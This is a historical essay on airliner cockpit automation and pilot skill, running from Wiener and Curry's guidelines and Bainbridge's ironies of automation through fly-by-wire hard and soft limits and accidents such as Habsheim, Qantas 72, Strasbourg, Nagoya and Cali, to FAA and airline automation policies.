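Wiener and Curry had reports from people who trained pilots that co-pilots who moved from automated wide-body jets to captains' seats on older, simpler aircraft had become noticeably less proficient. One training manager wrote that good first officers grew inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the L-1011, and that the airline had doubled their training time on route flights before they could command a 707. Many pilots had begun switching off the autopilot to keep in practice. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited a loss of flying proficiency.

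They ended with 15 guidelines, which ICAO reprinted in 1992. Pilots should be able to understand what a system is doing so that they can notice when it is wrong. The system should do the job the way pilots want it done. Some older autopilots rocked the wings so much when following beacons that many pilots flew from coast to coast with that function off. Designers should allow for different styles of flying and provide a way to check what the crew has entered. Airlines should train and assess pilots as monitors, and give them meaningful duties when automation leaves them little to do. False alarms should be rare enough that pilots still respond to real ones.

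None of the 15 calls for regular flying by hand. Wiener and Curry left open how fast manual skills fade, whether periodic practice prevents this, and how often pilots would need it. They also had no way to measure where the best point lay. Their cases show that automation can contribute to a crash, but nobody had counted the crashes it prevented, so the two cannot be compared.

### Bainbridge's ironies

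In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge combined such worries into a single argument. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from cockpits.

Bainbridge began with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates whatever can be specified and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are not selected for how well people do them, and they may have little to do with each other. Bainbridge reasoned from how engineers work and had no figures to support the argument. She remarked that people who collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them.

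Automation usually leaves the operator two jobs, watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires manual skill, and Bainbridge held that this skill decays without use, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. She cited studies in which experienced plant operators brought a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. She argued that an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. But the studies compared experts with novices and did not follow experts who had stopped practising, so the decay was a plausible inference in her paper.

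The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has no such time. Something has usually already gone wrong by then, so the takeover requires more skill than ordinary control, but the operator has had less practice.

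Bainbridge's best experimental evidence concerned monitoring. N. H. Mackworth's laboratory work, published in 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that it was "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm must do it, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Wiener and Curry had been more careful, pointing out that people in most vigilance experiments had to detect something simple, such as a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel has to combine distance, speed and consumption. It was therefore still uncertain whether the half-hour limit held in a cockpit.

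Another difficulty was that even an alert person cannot check a computer's decisions as they are made if the computer decides faster and from more data than a person can. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Two of Bainbridge's claims were about the future. The first was that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, a skill that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The second was that the most successful systems, which rarely needed a person, might need the greatest investment in training. Nobody could have tested either claim in 1983, but readers have kept returning to them, including Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012).

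She did not want operators to go back to manual control altogether. One study she cited found that people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She proposed that operators keep up their skills by taking hands-on control for a short period in every shift. If managers found that laughable, they would have to provide simulator practice. A simulator could not reproduce faults that nobody had foreseen, so operators would have to learn general strategies for handling them.

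### China Airlines Flight 006

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control. This happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP on 19 February 1985. According to NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the plane was nearly ten hours out of Taipei, at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, with 274 people aboard. The autopilot was on, and a performance computer, similar to the FMS but simpler, was managing speed and altitude.

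In light turbulence the computer reduced thrust and then restored it. The outer engine on the right wing did not respond, and about a minute and a half later it flamed out. Thrust was now greater on the left, which turned the nose to the right and tended to roll the aircraft the same way. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, and could turn the control wheel no more than about 23 degrees.

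The autopilot was also holding an altitude that the aircraft could not maintain on three engines, so the speed kept falling. The force that ailerons produce varies with the square of the airspeed, so each degree of aileron produced about 80% as much force at 225 knots as it had at 251. The autopilot therefore had to turn the wheel further and further to keep the wings where they were.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
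|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute the bank hardly changed while the autopilot turned the wheel to its limit. Once it could apply no more correction, the aircraft rolled. The captain, who was concerned about the falling speed, disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to the centre within seconds, which removed the correction that had been slowing the roll. He had not used the rudder, although Boeing taught pilots to trim it until the wheel was roughly centred before disconnecting the autopilot.

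The 747 rolled almost completely around, pointed nearly 70 degrees nose-down and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew, flying in cloud, thought the extreme readings on their attitude displays meant that the instruments had failed. The NTSB thought the pilots were most likely disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Forces of about five times gravity had helped to tear large pieces from the tail. He landed safely at San Francisco, though two people were seriously injured.

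The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The accident supports Bainbridge's points about monitoring and sudden takeovers better than her point about fading skill. The captain had never had an engine fail in flight, but he had handled such failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training. He had no comparable preparation for the dive, because neither China Airlines nor the major American airlines required recoveries from unusual attitudes in their wide-body simulator courses.

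Having a third crew member did not prevent it either. The flight engineer was trying to restart the engine, and the first officer called a second, off-duty engineer forward to help him. The first officer warned the captain about the speed and the bank. The autopilot's correction was never completely hidden, because the control wheel in front of the captain was turned well to the left the whole time. He had full legal authority and a working disconnect button, but he disconnected the autopilot without realising how much of the flying it had been doing.

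## 1988 to 2008: fly-by-wire and the dispute over who has the last word

Once the captain of China Airlines 006 had disconnected the autopilot, he could move the 747's controls as far as they would go. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. Each pilot steers with a sidestick, a short handle beside the seat, and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, unlike in the 747, the computers keep that movement within certain limits, however hard the pilot pulls.

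### What the sidestick controls

In older airliners, each position of the control column corresponds to a position of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. In the A320, the pilot moves the stick forward or back to request a load factor, the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight, and sideways to request a rate of roll. The load factor is 1 g in steady level flight, and at 2 g everyone aboard feels twice as heavy. FlyByWire Simulations, a project that recreates the A320 for flight simulators, calls this method of pitch control "load demand".

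If a pilot pulls back far enough to request 1.2 g, the computers raise the elevators and keep adjusting them to hold the measured load factor at 1.2. When the pilot releases the stick, the request returns to 1 g and the aircraft holds its new path. If a gust then lifts the nose, the computers lower it again. They also trim the aircraft. Billings noted that this saves pilots a chore but removes something they used to feel through the controls.

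A control law is the rule that turns the pilot's input and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law applies when everything is working. Code7700's *Airbus control laws* lists normal law's five protections, which cover angle of attack, load factor, pitch, speed and bank.

*A320 Flight Controls*, an online guide, gives a bank limit of 67 degrees and load factor limits of +2.5 g and −1 g. The bank and load limits are consistent, because the load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a level turn at 67 degrees would need about 2.6 g, slightly more than the computers allow. The speed limit takes effect more gradually. According to *A320 flight control laws*, a pilot who holds the stick fully forward in a dive will exceed the maximum operating speed, but about 16 knots beyond it the stick can no longer push the nose down.

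Angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift increases with it up to a critical angle, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. The *Final report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988* (1988), by the French accident investigators BEA, gives the figures for an A320 with its flaps set for a slow approach. At 14.5 degrees, the control law changes so that the stick controls angle of attack instead of load factor. Even with the stick fully back, the angle cannot exceed 17.5 degrees. A separate function called alpha floor adds thrust automatically at 15 degrees, but only above a height of 100 feet.

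These protections depend on computers and sensors, so the aircraft loses them as equipment fails. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* gives as examples the loss of a flight control computer, an air data unit or both engines. The sequence below combines FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320* with a description of the similar A330 in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

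| Control law | When it applies | What remains of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No failure, or a single one | All of them |
| Alternate | Certain double or triple failures | No stall protection; some other limits remain in altered form |
| Direct | Further failures | None; the surfaces move in proportion to the stick |
| Mechanical backup | Loss of all electrical power | None; pilots use the trim wheel and rudder pedals until power returns |

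An A320 can therefore stall after a failure that has already made it harder to fly, as Air France 447, an A330, did in alternate law in 2009. Billings had asked in 1991 whether pilots who believed the aircraft protected them from control errors would pay less attention to its limits.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus' *Safety innovation 7* (2023) describes the protections as preventing the aircraft from exceeding critical operational limits. The case for making such limits hard is clearest in an emergency, such as a warning of a mountain ahead. The pilot has to climb as steeply as possible without stalling the wings or overstressing them, and the strongest safe pull depends on the speed. Lift varies with the square of speed, so the highest load factor the wings can produce is

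(speed / stalling speed in level flight)².

Suppose an aircraft stalls at 150 knots in level flight. At 180 knots, any pull above 1.44 g will stall it. At 300 knots, its wings could produce 4 g, which might damage the structure. In a conventional aircraft, a frightened pilot has to find the right pull by feel. In an A320, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft at whichever limit it reaches first.

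Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. Airways' *Airbus flight laws* describes this approach as "command, don't constrain". The 777 has a conventional control column and wheel. If it banks beyond about 35 degrees, the computers turn the wheel back towards level, but a pilot who holds the wheel against that force can bank further. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, which does not have fly-by-wire controls, already used the same principle. Billings reported that pilots could override its angle-of-attack protection by applying extra force.

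The main argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Regulators require an airliner's structure to withstand 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g for three seconds without breaking. A pilot about to hit the ground might reasonably accept a bent wing, but a hard limit rules out that choice. Billings thought airline pilots might, on extremely rare occasions, need to reach or exceed structural and engine limits to cope with a very serious failure.

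Fighter designers had the same disagreement. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 became harder to handle as it approached its limits but let the pilot go past them. Billings quoted the chief test pilot of Mikoyan, the MiG's designer, as saying that the MiG-29's approach "allows a pilot to use his intellect and initiative to their fullest extent". The test pilot conceded that an air force would not necessarily prefer it.

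Either side could cite China Airlines 006. Its captain pulled about 5 g to recover from the dive. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented that, and nobody knows whether a gentler recovery would have been enough. But a system that resisted extreme bank might have kept the 747 from rolling over.

Both designs resist a pilot who approaches the limits of the flight envelope. The disagreement is about whether a mistake there is more likely to come from a pilot pulling too hard or from a designer failing to anticipate the situation. Billings observed that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence either way.

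### Habsheim

On 26 June 1988 an Air France A320, delivered two days earlier, flew past an air show at Habsheim in eastern France with 136 people aboard. The captain had told the first officer that he would make the first pass at 100 feet, with the landing gear down, alpha floor disengaged and the angle of attack at its maximum. The first officer was to adjust the thrust to hold that height. But the aircraft sank to about 30 feet with its engines idling. A forest averaging 12 metres (about 40 feet) high began 60 metres beyond the end of the grass runway.

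| Seconds before the trees (approximate) | Height | Speed | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 ft | 151 knots | Idle |
| 17 | 50 ft | 141 knots | Idle |
| 13 | 40 ft | 132 knots | Idle |
| 7 | 32 ft | 123 knots | Idle |
| 5 | About 30 ft | 122 knots | Captain selects full thrust |
| 1 | About 30 ft | 112 knots | Fans at 67% |
| 0 | About 30 ft | 114 knots | Fans at 83–84% |

The tail touched the treetops first, and the aircraft sank into the forest and caught fire. A woman and two children died.

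The pilots said afterwards that the engines had not delivered the thrust they asked for. The investigators checked this against the flight data recorder, the engine noise on the cockpit voice recorder, and the soundtrack of a spectator's video. All three showed the engines speeding up as soon as the captain moved the levers. The rules allowed eight seconds for the engines to reach the thrust needed to climb away, but the aircraft reached the trees little more than five seconds after he moved the levers. Engineers later found the combustion chambers almost completely blocked with wood and leaves, which explained why the engines had nearly stopped by the final impact.

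The first reading of the data recorder had garbled eight seconds of the approach. BEA attributed this to dust or a fold in the tape, and said that cleaning and smoothing the tape fixed it. Anyone who doubted that explanation would still have to account for the video, which did not come from the aircraft. The two pilots reserved their comments on the draft report for the judicial inquiry.

The commission attributed the accident to a combination of very low height, a slow and falling speed, idling engines and late application of thrust. In its statement of cause, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, it added that if the descent below 100 feet was not deliberate, the crew may have missed visual and spoken indications of their height. The preparation was also poor. Air France's planners had studied a different runway, and the airline's minimum height of 100 feet for such displays conflicted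 with a French rule requiring 170 feet.

The captain had the stick fully back at the end and the aircraft did not climb, but the pilots did not blame the flight controls. The stall protection had been active for about four seconds, but the angle of attack had reached only about 15 degrees, short of the 17.5-degree limit. The investigators calculated that an earlier or faster pull could have raised the angle further, but that the aircraft would still have hit the trees because of the extra drag unless the captain had also added thrust sooner.

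At Habsheim, the A320 was flying too low for alpha floor, its automatic thrust protection, to work, but its angle-of-attack limit remained active. The captain had planned to disengage alpha floor anyway. Billings was therefore only partly right to cite the flight as a case in which pilots escaped the aircraft's limits by flying too low for them to work.

Habsheim therefore gives critics of hard limits little support, but it does not show that hard limits are better either. An aircraft flying that slowly with its engines at idle has almost no lift to spare, whether the pilot or the computer has final authority. The A320 entered the trees without stalling, and 133 people survived, but nobody can say whether an older jet flown the same way would have stalled first.

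The plan for the flight may be more revealing, because flying passengers past a crowd at the maximum angle of attack is much easier to consider in an aircraft that is supposed to be unable to stall. That fits Billings's worry about mindfulness, but one display flight by a captain who ran Air France's A320 training is weak evidence of how ordinary crews behaved.

### Qantas Flight 72

Twenty years later, a hard limit did act against a pilot who was right. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard when one of the three units that supply air data began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received false warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. The captain took over by hand, and two minutes after the trouble began, the nose dropped sharply.

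Engineers often protect a system with three sensors by using the middle value, so that a single bad reading has no effect. Airbus had a reason not to do this with angle of attack. Two of the three sensors are close together on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, with these safeguards:

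1. If either value differed too much from the middle one of the three, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without checking it against the middle value.

A first spike triggered the 1.2-second wait but was too short for the computers to reject the unit. Just as the wait ended, a second spike gave an angle of 50.6 degrees, while sensor 2 correctly gave about 2.3. The average of the two was about 26 degrees, which would mean a deep stall, whereas the middle value would have been 2.3.

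The computers moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. Four of those degrees came from the stall protection and six from a separate function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angles of attack. The captain pulled back immediately, but his stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The A330 reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less steeply, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

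Airbus had reviewed the design, analysed its safety, and tested it in simulations before the aircraft entered service, but missed this combination. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus has since changed the calculation.

The accident confirms what supporters of soft limits say about designers' foresight. The autopilot disconnect button was no help, because the autopilot was already off and the computers that overrode the captain's inputs were the ones he needed to fly the aircraft.

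It is less clear that a soft limit would have spared the passengers. The elevators moved before the captain could react, so being able to overpower them might only have shortened the dive. More than half of the first elevator movement came from the function that counters pitch-up, which is not one of the five protections and also works in alternate law. That function probably also accounted for most of the second pitch-down. Soft limits do not protect against bad data in general, since a false angle of attack also set off the trim system on Boeing's 737 MAX, which had conventional controls.

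One accident also does not show that hard limits do more harm than good. Nobody died on Qantas 72, and the ATSB thought the same fault was very unlikely to cause a worse outcome. Below 500 feet, the stall protection had a two-second delay, so such a short spike could not trigger it. Judging the design as a whole would require knowing how many stalls it had prevented, and pilots may never notice or report those.

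### Do hard limits meet Billings's principles?

Billings defined human-centred automation as automation designed to work cooperatively with people towards stated objectives. He started from the principle that the responsible pilot must be in command, informed, and able to monitor the systems, which must be predictable. He added that the systems must also monitor the pilot, because people are fallible too, and that pilot and systems must each know what the other is trying to do.

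Hard limits suit some of Billings's aims well. He wanted cockpits to tolerate errors as well as discourage them, and he gave the A320's limits as an example of a design that does so. The limits are also fairly predictable in normal law.

Whether hard limits take command away from pilots is harder to settle. Billings wrote that they put designers, "rather than pilots, in the position of ultimate command", and that pilots should regard such limits on their authority with extreme wariness. He did not reject them outright, and said the issue would not be simply resolved. A defender of Airbus could reply that a limit just short of the stalling angle takes away nothing useful, because no pilot can keep a wing flying beyond that angle. This is a good reply as long as the computers have the correct angle of attack. On Qantas 72 their figure was wrong by about 24 degrees, and the captain lost control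 that the wings could still have given him. The load-factor limit is also more restrictive than physics requires, because the structure has strength in reserve.

Hard limits therefore do not meet the first principle if it is read literally, although the exception applies only in situations that most pilots will never encounter. The principle alone does not show whether the exception prevents more deaths than it causes.

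Keeping the pilot informed is also a problem with soft limits, but the Airbus designs made it harder in some ways. The A320's two sidesticks are not connected, so neither pilot can see or feel how the other is moving the stick, and the thrust levers stay still when the autothrust changes the power. Billings said in 1991 that the unconnected sticks had caused no known problems and that pilots usually seemed able to get the information they needed from the displays. In a later book, Billings named complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity as the main problems with cockpit automation.

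The Qantas crew had trouble with all four. Like most airliners, the A330 did not display angle of attack, so they could not see the value the computers were acting on. So many messages were scrolling past that they could not deal with them or silence the alarms. After the second dive, one message correctly showed that the aircraft was in alternate law, but the automatic trim had stopped working, and the crew concluded that they were in direct law.

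## 1989 to 2008: mode confusion, the first official review and reliance as company policy

The Qantas crew misjudged which control law was active. Airline pilots had been making similar mistakes about autopilot modes for roughly twenty years by then, and researchers had been recording them.

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The 757 was an early "glass cockpit" aircraft, with computer-driven screens in place of many dials. Its pilots were enthusiastic about it but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload and errors. In the conference slides *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener added that crews spent less time looking outside near airports, and that their training was good overall but focused too much on automation and too little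 on basics.

About 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots gave these opinions on a five-point scale, so their answers did not show what the surprises were.

### What pilots misunderstood

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, of Ohio State University, sent 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline a questionnaire asking them to describe actual incidents (Sarter and Woods 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Only 135 replied, so the results are a poor guide to how common each problem was, but the descriptions are specific.

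Many involved vertical navigation, in which the FMS controls the climb or descent. In one case, a controller had stopped the climb at 29,000 feet, but the crew had left the planned cruising altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. When they got it to descend, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum limit.

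Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had requested. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not maintain at a safe speed. The autopilot then switched to a mode that kept the speed safe and let the rate change, sometimes dramatically.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, and then tested 20 pilots one at a time in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while carrying out tasks and answering questions.

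Fewer than six of the 20 had any trouble with routine work such as changing the route or programming a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about less familiar situations:

| Question | Pilots who gave an incomplete or wrong answer, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | 16 |
| Which autothrottle modes will the display show during take-off? | 15 |
| How can you leave approach mode once it has captured both radio beams? | 17 |
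| At what height does go-around mode become available? | 15 |

The take-off question matters most. On this aircraft the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward until the speed reaches 64 knots, after which the pilot can move them freely. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots and lets go, they advance again unless the autothrottle is off. Sixteen pilots described the procedure without disconnecting it. Three noticed the omission when asked about it directly, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand. Some of the 16 might still have coped on a real runway, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would think of holding them.

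Pilots could also need to leave approach mode urgently, for example if a controller ordered a turn to avoid other traffic. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and seven more mixed effective methods with ineffective ones. Later in the flight, the experimenters made the radio beam that guides the descent fail. The beam's indicator and the flight director bars vanished from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

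Experience helped pilots avoid some mistakes. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once but forgot to engage the mode that would use it. Experience did less to reveal gaps in pilots' knowledge, because a pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards.

Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots had trouble mostly with moving between levels of automation, and less with the switch from automatic to manual flight, which was the usual worry. If so, hours of hand flying would not have taught these pilots what they lacked. But they still needed to fly manually when they could not get out of a mode. In one of the survey incidents, a crew on final approach had to stop descending and turn 90 degrees left. They tried two other modes, found that neither would engage, and turned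 off all the automatic flight systems.

The designs were partly to blame. Gawron describes a later analysis in which Sanjay Vakil and John Hansman counted the possible paths through the automation of four Boeing types. Mode transitions were extremely complex by this measure, and the 93 pilots in an accompanying survey also found them troublesome.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an A320, was descending towards Strasbourg. Its autopilot could follow either a descent angle or a vertical speed, and the pilots set the target for both in the same window, where 3.3 meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and 33 meant a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute.

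The rate of descent is the speed over the ground multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so the intended descent would have been

14,700 × 0.0577 ≈ 850 feet a minute.

At the same speed, 3,300 feet a minute is a slope of nearly 13 degrees. After thirty seconds the aircraft would be more than 1,200 feet too low. Flight 148 flew into a mountain ridge, and 87 of the 96 people aboard died.

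The French investigators established that the aircraft had descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, but they could not say with certainty why. They thought it rather probable that the pilots had confused the two modes or set the wrong value, and highly unlikely that the selector panel had a fault. Gawron, like many later writers, however, states as fact that the crew had selected the wrong mode.

The crew did not stop the descent, whatever started it. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested how easily pilots could miss such a descent. They asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using the descent-angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly engaged vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well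 below its path, although they had made no error of their own and had little to do except watch. The sample was small and the experiment cannot settle what happened at Strasbourg, but it suggests that expecting the crew to notice the descent was asking a lot.

### Nagoya and Cali

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was about to land at Nagoya, Japan, when its crew unintentionally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots still meant to land and pushed the nose down while the autopilot was trimming the aircraft to climb.

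The pilot's push moved the elevators, at the back of the horizontal tail, while the autopilot's trim tilted the whole horizontal tail, which has a much stronger effect. For a while the two roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending as the trim moved further towards nose-up. The pilots believed they had turned off go-around mode. The nose eventually rose out of control, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

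This was nearly the reverse of Eastern 401, where a light push on the column probably cancelled altitude hold when nobody wanted it cancelled. The pilots at Nagoya needed to disconnect the autopilot, but a sustained push on the column failed to do so. They had the legal authority to land and a button that would have turned the autopilot off, but to use the button they first had to understand what they were pushing against. More practice at landing by hand would not obviously have helped them understand this.

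The accident at Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995 is a better argument for reverting to basics. An American Airlines 757 was approaching at night when the controller offered the crew a runway they could approach more directly. They accepted, which left them little time to prepare. They needed a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their chart. When a pilot typed R, the FMS displayed a list of beacons, but Rozo was not on it because the database stored it under its full name. The pilot selected the first entry, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards Romeo and the mountains.

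The crew noticed the turn and steered back to the right, but they were still descending and no longer sure where they were. The aircraft struck a mountain, killing 159 people. The Colombian investigators cited, among other causes, the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation once the FMS became confusing. Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999), in *Transition to Glass*, likewise thought the crew had relied too much on automation when hand flying and basic instruments would have been enough. I put more weight on the instruments than on the hand flying, because a pilot steering by hand still needs to know the aircraft's position to avoid terrain.

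The Cali crash also changed the argument in the United States. According to Wiener and colleagues, it was the first time a major American airline had lost a large glass-cockpit airliner, and the airline had a reputation for excellent training. Until then people could blame foreign crews or Airbus designs. In February 1996 the magazine Aviation Week called pilots' training in flight management systems "clearly inadequate". By September its editors had shifted their criticism to the manufacturers, under the heading "Training is no band-aid for bad design".

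### The FAA's review of 1996

After Nagoya the FAA set up a team to examine how crews and automation worked together. Kathy Abbott of NASA led it with two FAA officials, Stephen Slotte and Donald Stimson, and its members included European regulators and university researchers. The FAA published the team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, in 1996.

The team studied accidents, incidents and other signs of trouble, and concluded that the problem was not confined to any one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region. Such evidence can reveal a widespread weakness but not how often automation prevents an accident. Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper had the same gap.

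The team found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and in their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of the active mode, the flight path, the aircraft's energy and the nearby terrain. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported the team's finding that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what the automation could do and how it behaved. Pilots also disagreed widely about which modes suited which phase of flight, and about whether to use automation or switch it off in unusual situations, when a crew has least time to discuss the matter.

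There were 51 recommendations, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. FlightGlobal listed the main ones:

- The FAA should update its standards for autopilots, and check new cockpits for features likely to lead crews into error before approving them.
- Manufacturers should make human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, a core part of cockpit design.
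- Regulators and airlines should review whether minimum training standards and training methods still suited modern cockpits.

The first of these addressed a gap in the certification rules. Wiener and colleagues pointed out that the rules dated from before sophisticated flight management systems, so the FAA had had no standard to enforce. Learmount reported that the team acknowledged the economic pressure against safety changes not strongly tied to an accident, but warned that more accidents could follow if nobody acted soon. A joint government and industry group later updated the review (PARC/CAST, 2013).

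### How reliance became normal

Airlines had good reasons to want pilots to use the equipment. The stated purpose of Continental Airlines' 1994 policy, which Wiener and colleagues reprint, was to improve precision and reduce workload. Automation also saved fuel by setting the engines efficiently and letting aircraft fly direct routes. Regulations required it for some approaches in poor visibility. Wiener and Curry had also noted that it reduces differences between individual pilots, which matters to a company that assigns strangers to fly together.

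The safety record also seemed to favor automation. Boeing calculated that glass-cockpit aircraft flew considerably longer between losses than older types, even after it added the 757 accidents. Wiener and colleagues found the comparison hard to interpret, since the newer aircraft also had better engines and warning systems and had flown in a safer period. Still, those figures would have given an airline manager in 1997 little reason to tell crews to turn the automation off.

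In the early and mid-1980s, about 15 to 17% of pilots moving to a glass cockpit failed the training course, compared with less than 1% for conventional aircraft. Airlines redesigned the courses and bought expensive training devices, and the failure rate fell to about 1 or 2%. At Continental, two of 148 pilots failed the 757 course. This was a success, although Sarter and Woods had found that pilots could pass such a course, handle routine flights well, and still not understand the system.

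It is harder to establish how far airlines made reliance a written policy, because the evidence is mostly what pilots and trainers said about the pressure on them. A captain told Wiener in the 1989 study that FAA examiners had spent years turning things off, and "now they make us turn everything on". Terry Newman, a British test pilot who served on the FAA team, complained that airlines encouraged pilots to use automation at every opportunity. Thomas Chidester of American Airlines wrote in 1994 that many pilots felt pressed to always use the highest mode available. In a confidential report to NASA, a pilot who had missed an altitude restriction while trying to program the descent admitted being reluctant to go back to basic skills, and blamed this partly on an "official" insistence that the technology was an essential part of the two-pilot crew.

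Some written policies took the opposite line. Delta was the first airline to adopt a statement of automation philosophy, and Continental followed. Both required pilots to be proficient in every mode but left the choice of mode to the crew. "If automation helps, use it," Continental told them. "If it hinders, go back to basics." A committee there proposed printing the options as a ladder, which the airline never adopted:

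| Level | Who flies | What guides the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Pilot, by hand | Raw data |
| II | Pilot, by hand | Flight director |
| III | Autopilot and autothrottle | Targets the pilots select |
| IV | Autopilot and autothrottle | The route and vertical profile in the FMS |

A policy like this formally protects pilots' authority, but it helps less when an examiner marks a pilot down for using anything below level IV. American Airlines was already encouraging its pilots to choose among modes in 1994, the year before the Cali crash, so the advice alone was evidently not enough. In 1985, Renwick Curry had asked for a more practical measure, which he called "turn-it-off training".

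By 2000 the FAA wanted every airline to take a position on automation. Its *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2000) included an automation philosophy and guidance on choosing the appropriate level of automation in its template for company procedures, but did not say what the philosophy should be. It also warned about crews who follow one procedure on check flights and another in daily flying, and advised airlines to treat this as a sign that the procedure might be at fault.

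In late 2005 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, asked a group to draft a model policy. The team limited the work to mode confusion and mode awareness, and the group based its model on practices already common in the industry. Three years later the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) was still reporting on the problem, and quoted the American airlines' association as wanting near-term action against common mode errors.

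### "Children of the Magenta"

In 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, a captain who trained pilots at American Airlines, made the best-known protest in a lecture that came to be called "Children of the Magenta", after the colour of the programmed route on the map display. The "children" were pilots who followed the magenta line wherever it led and kept reprogramming the computer when the line was wrong.

Vanderburgh taught pilots to keep using automation but to match its level to the task, and to drop to a lower level when the higher one took too much attention. If a controller changes the runway close to the airport, the crew can dial in a heading. If the aircraft is about to hit something, the pilot should disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and fly.

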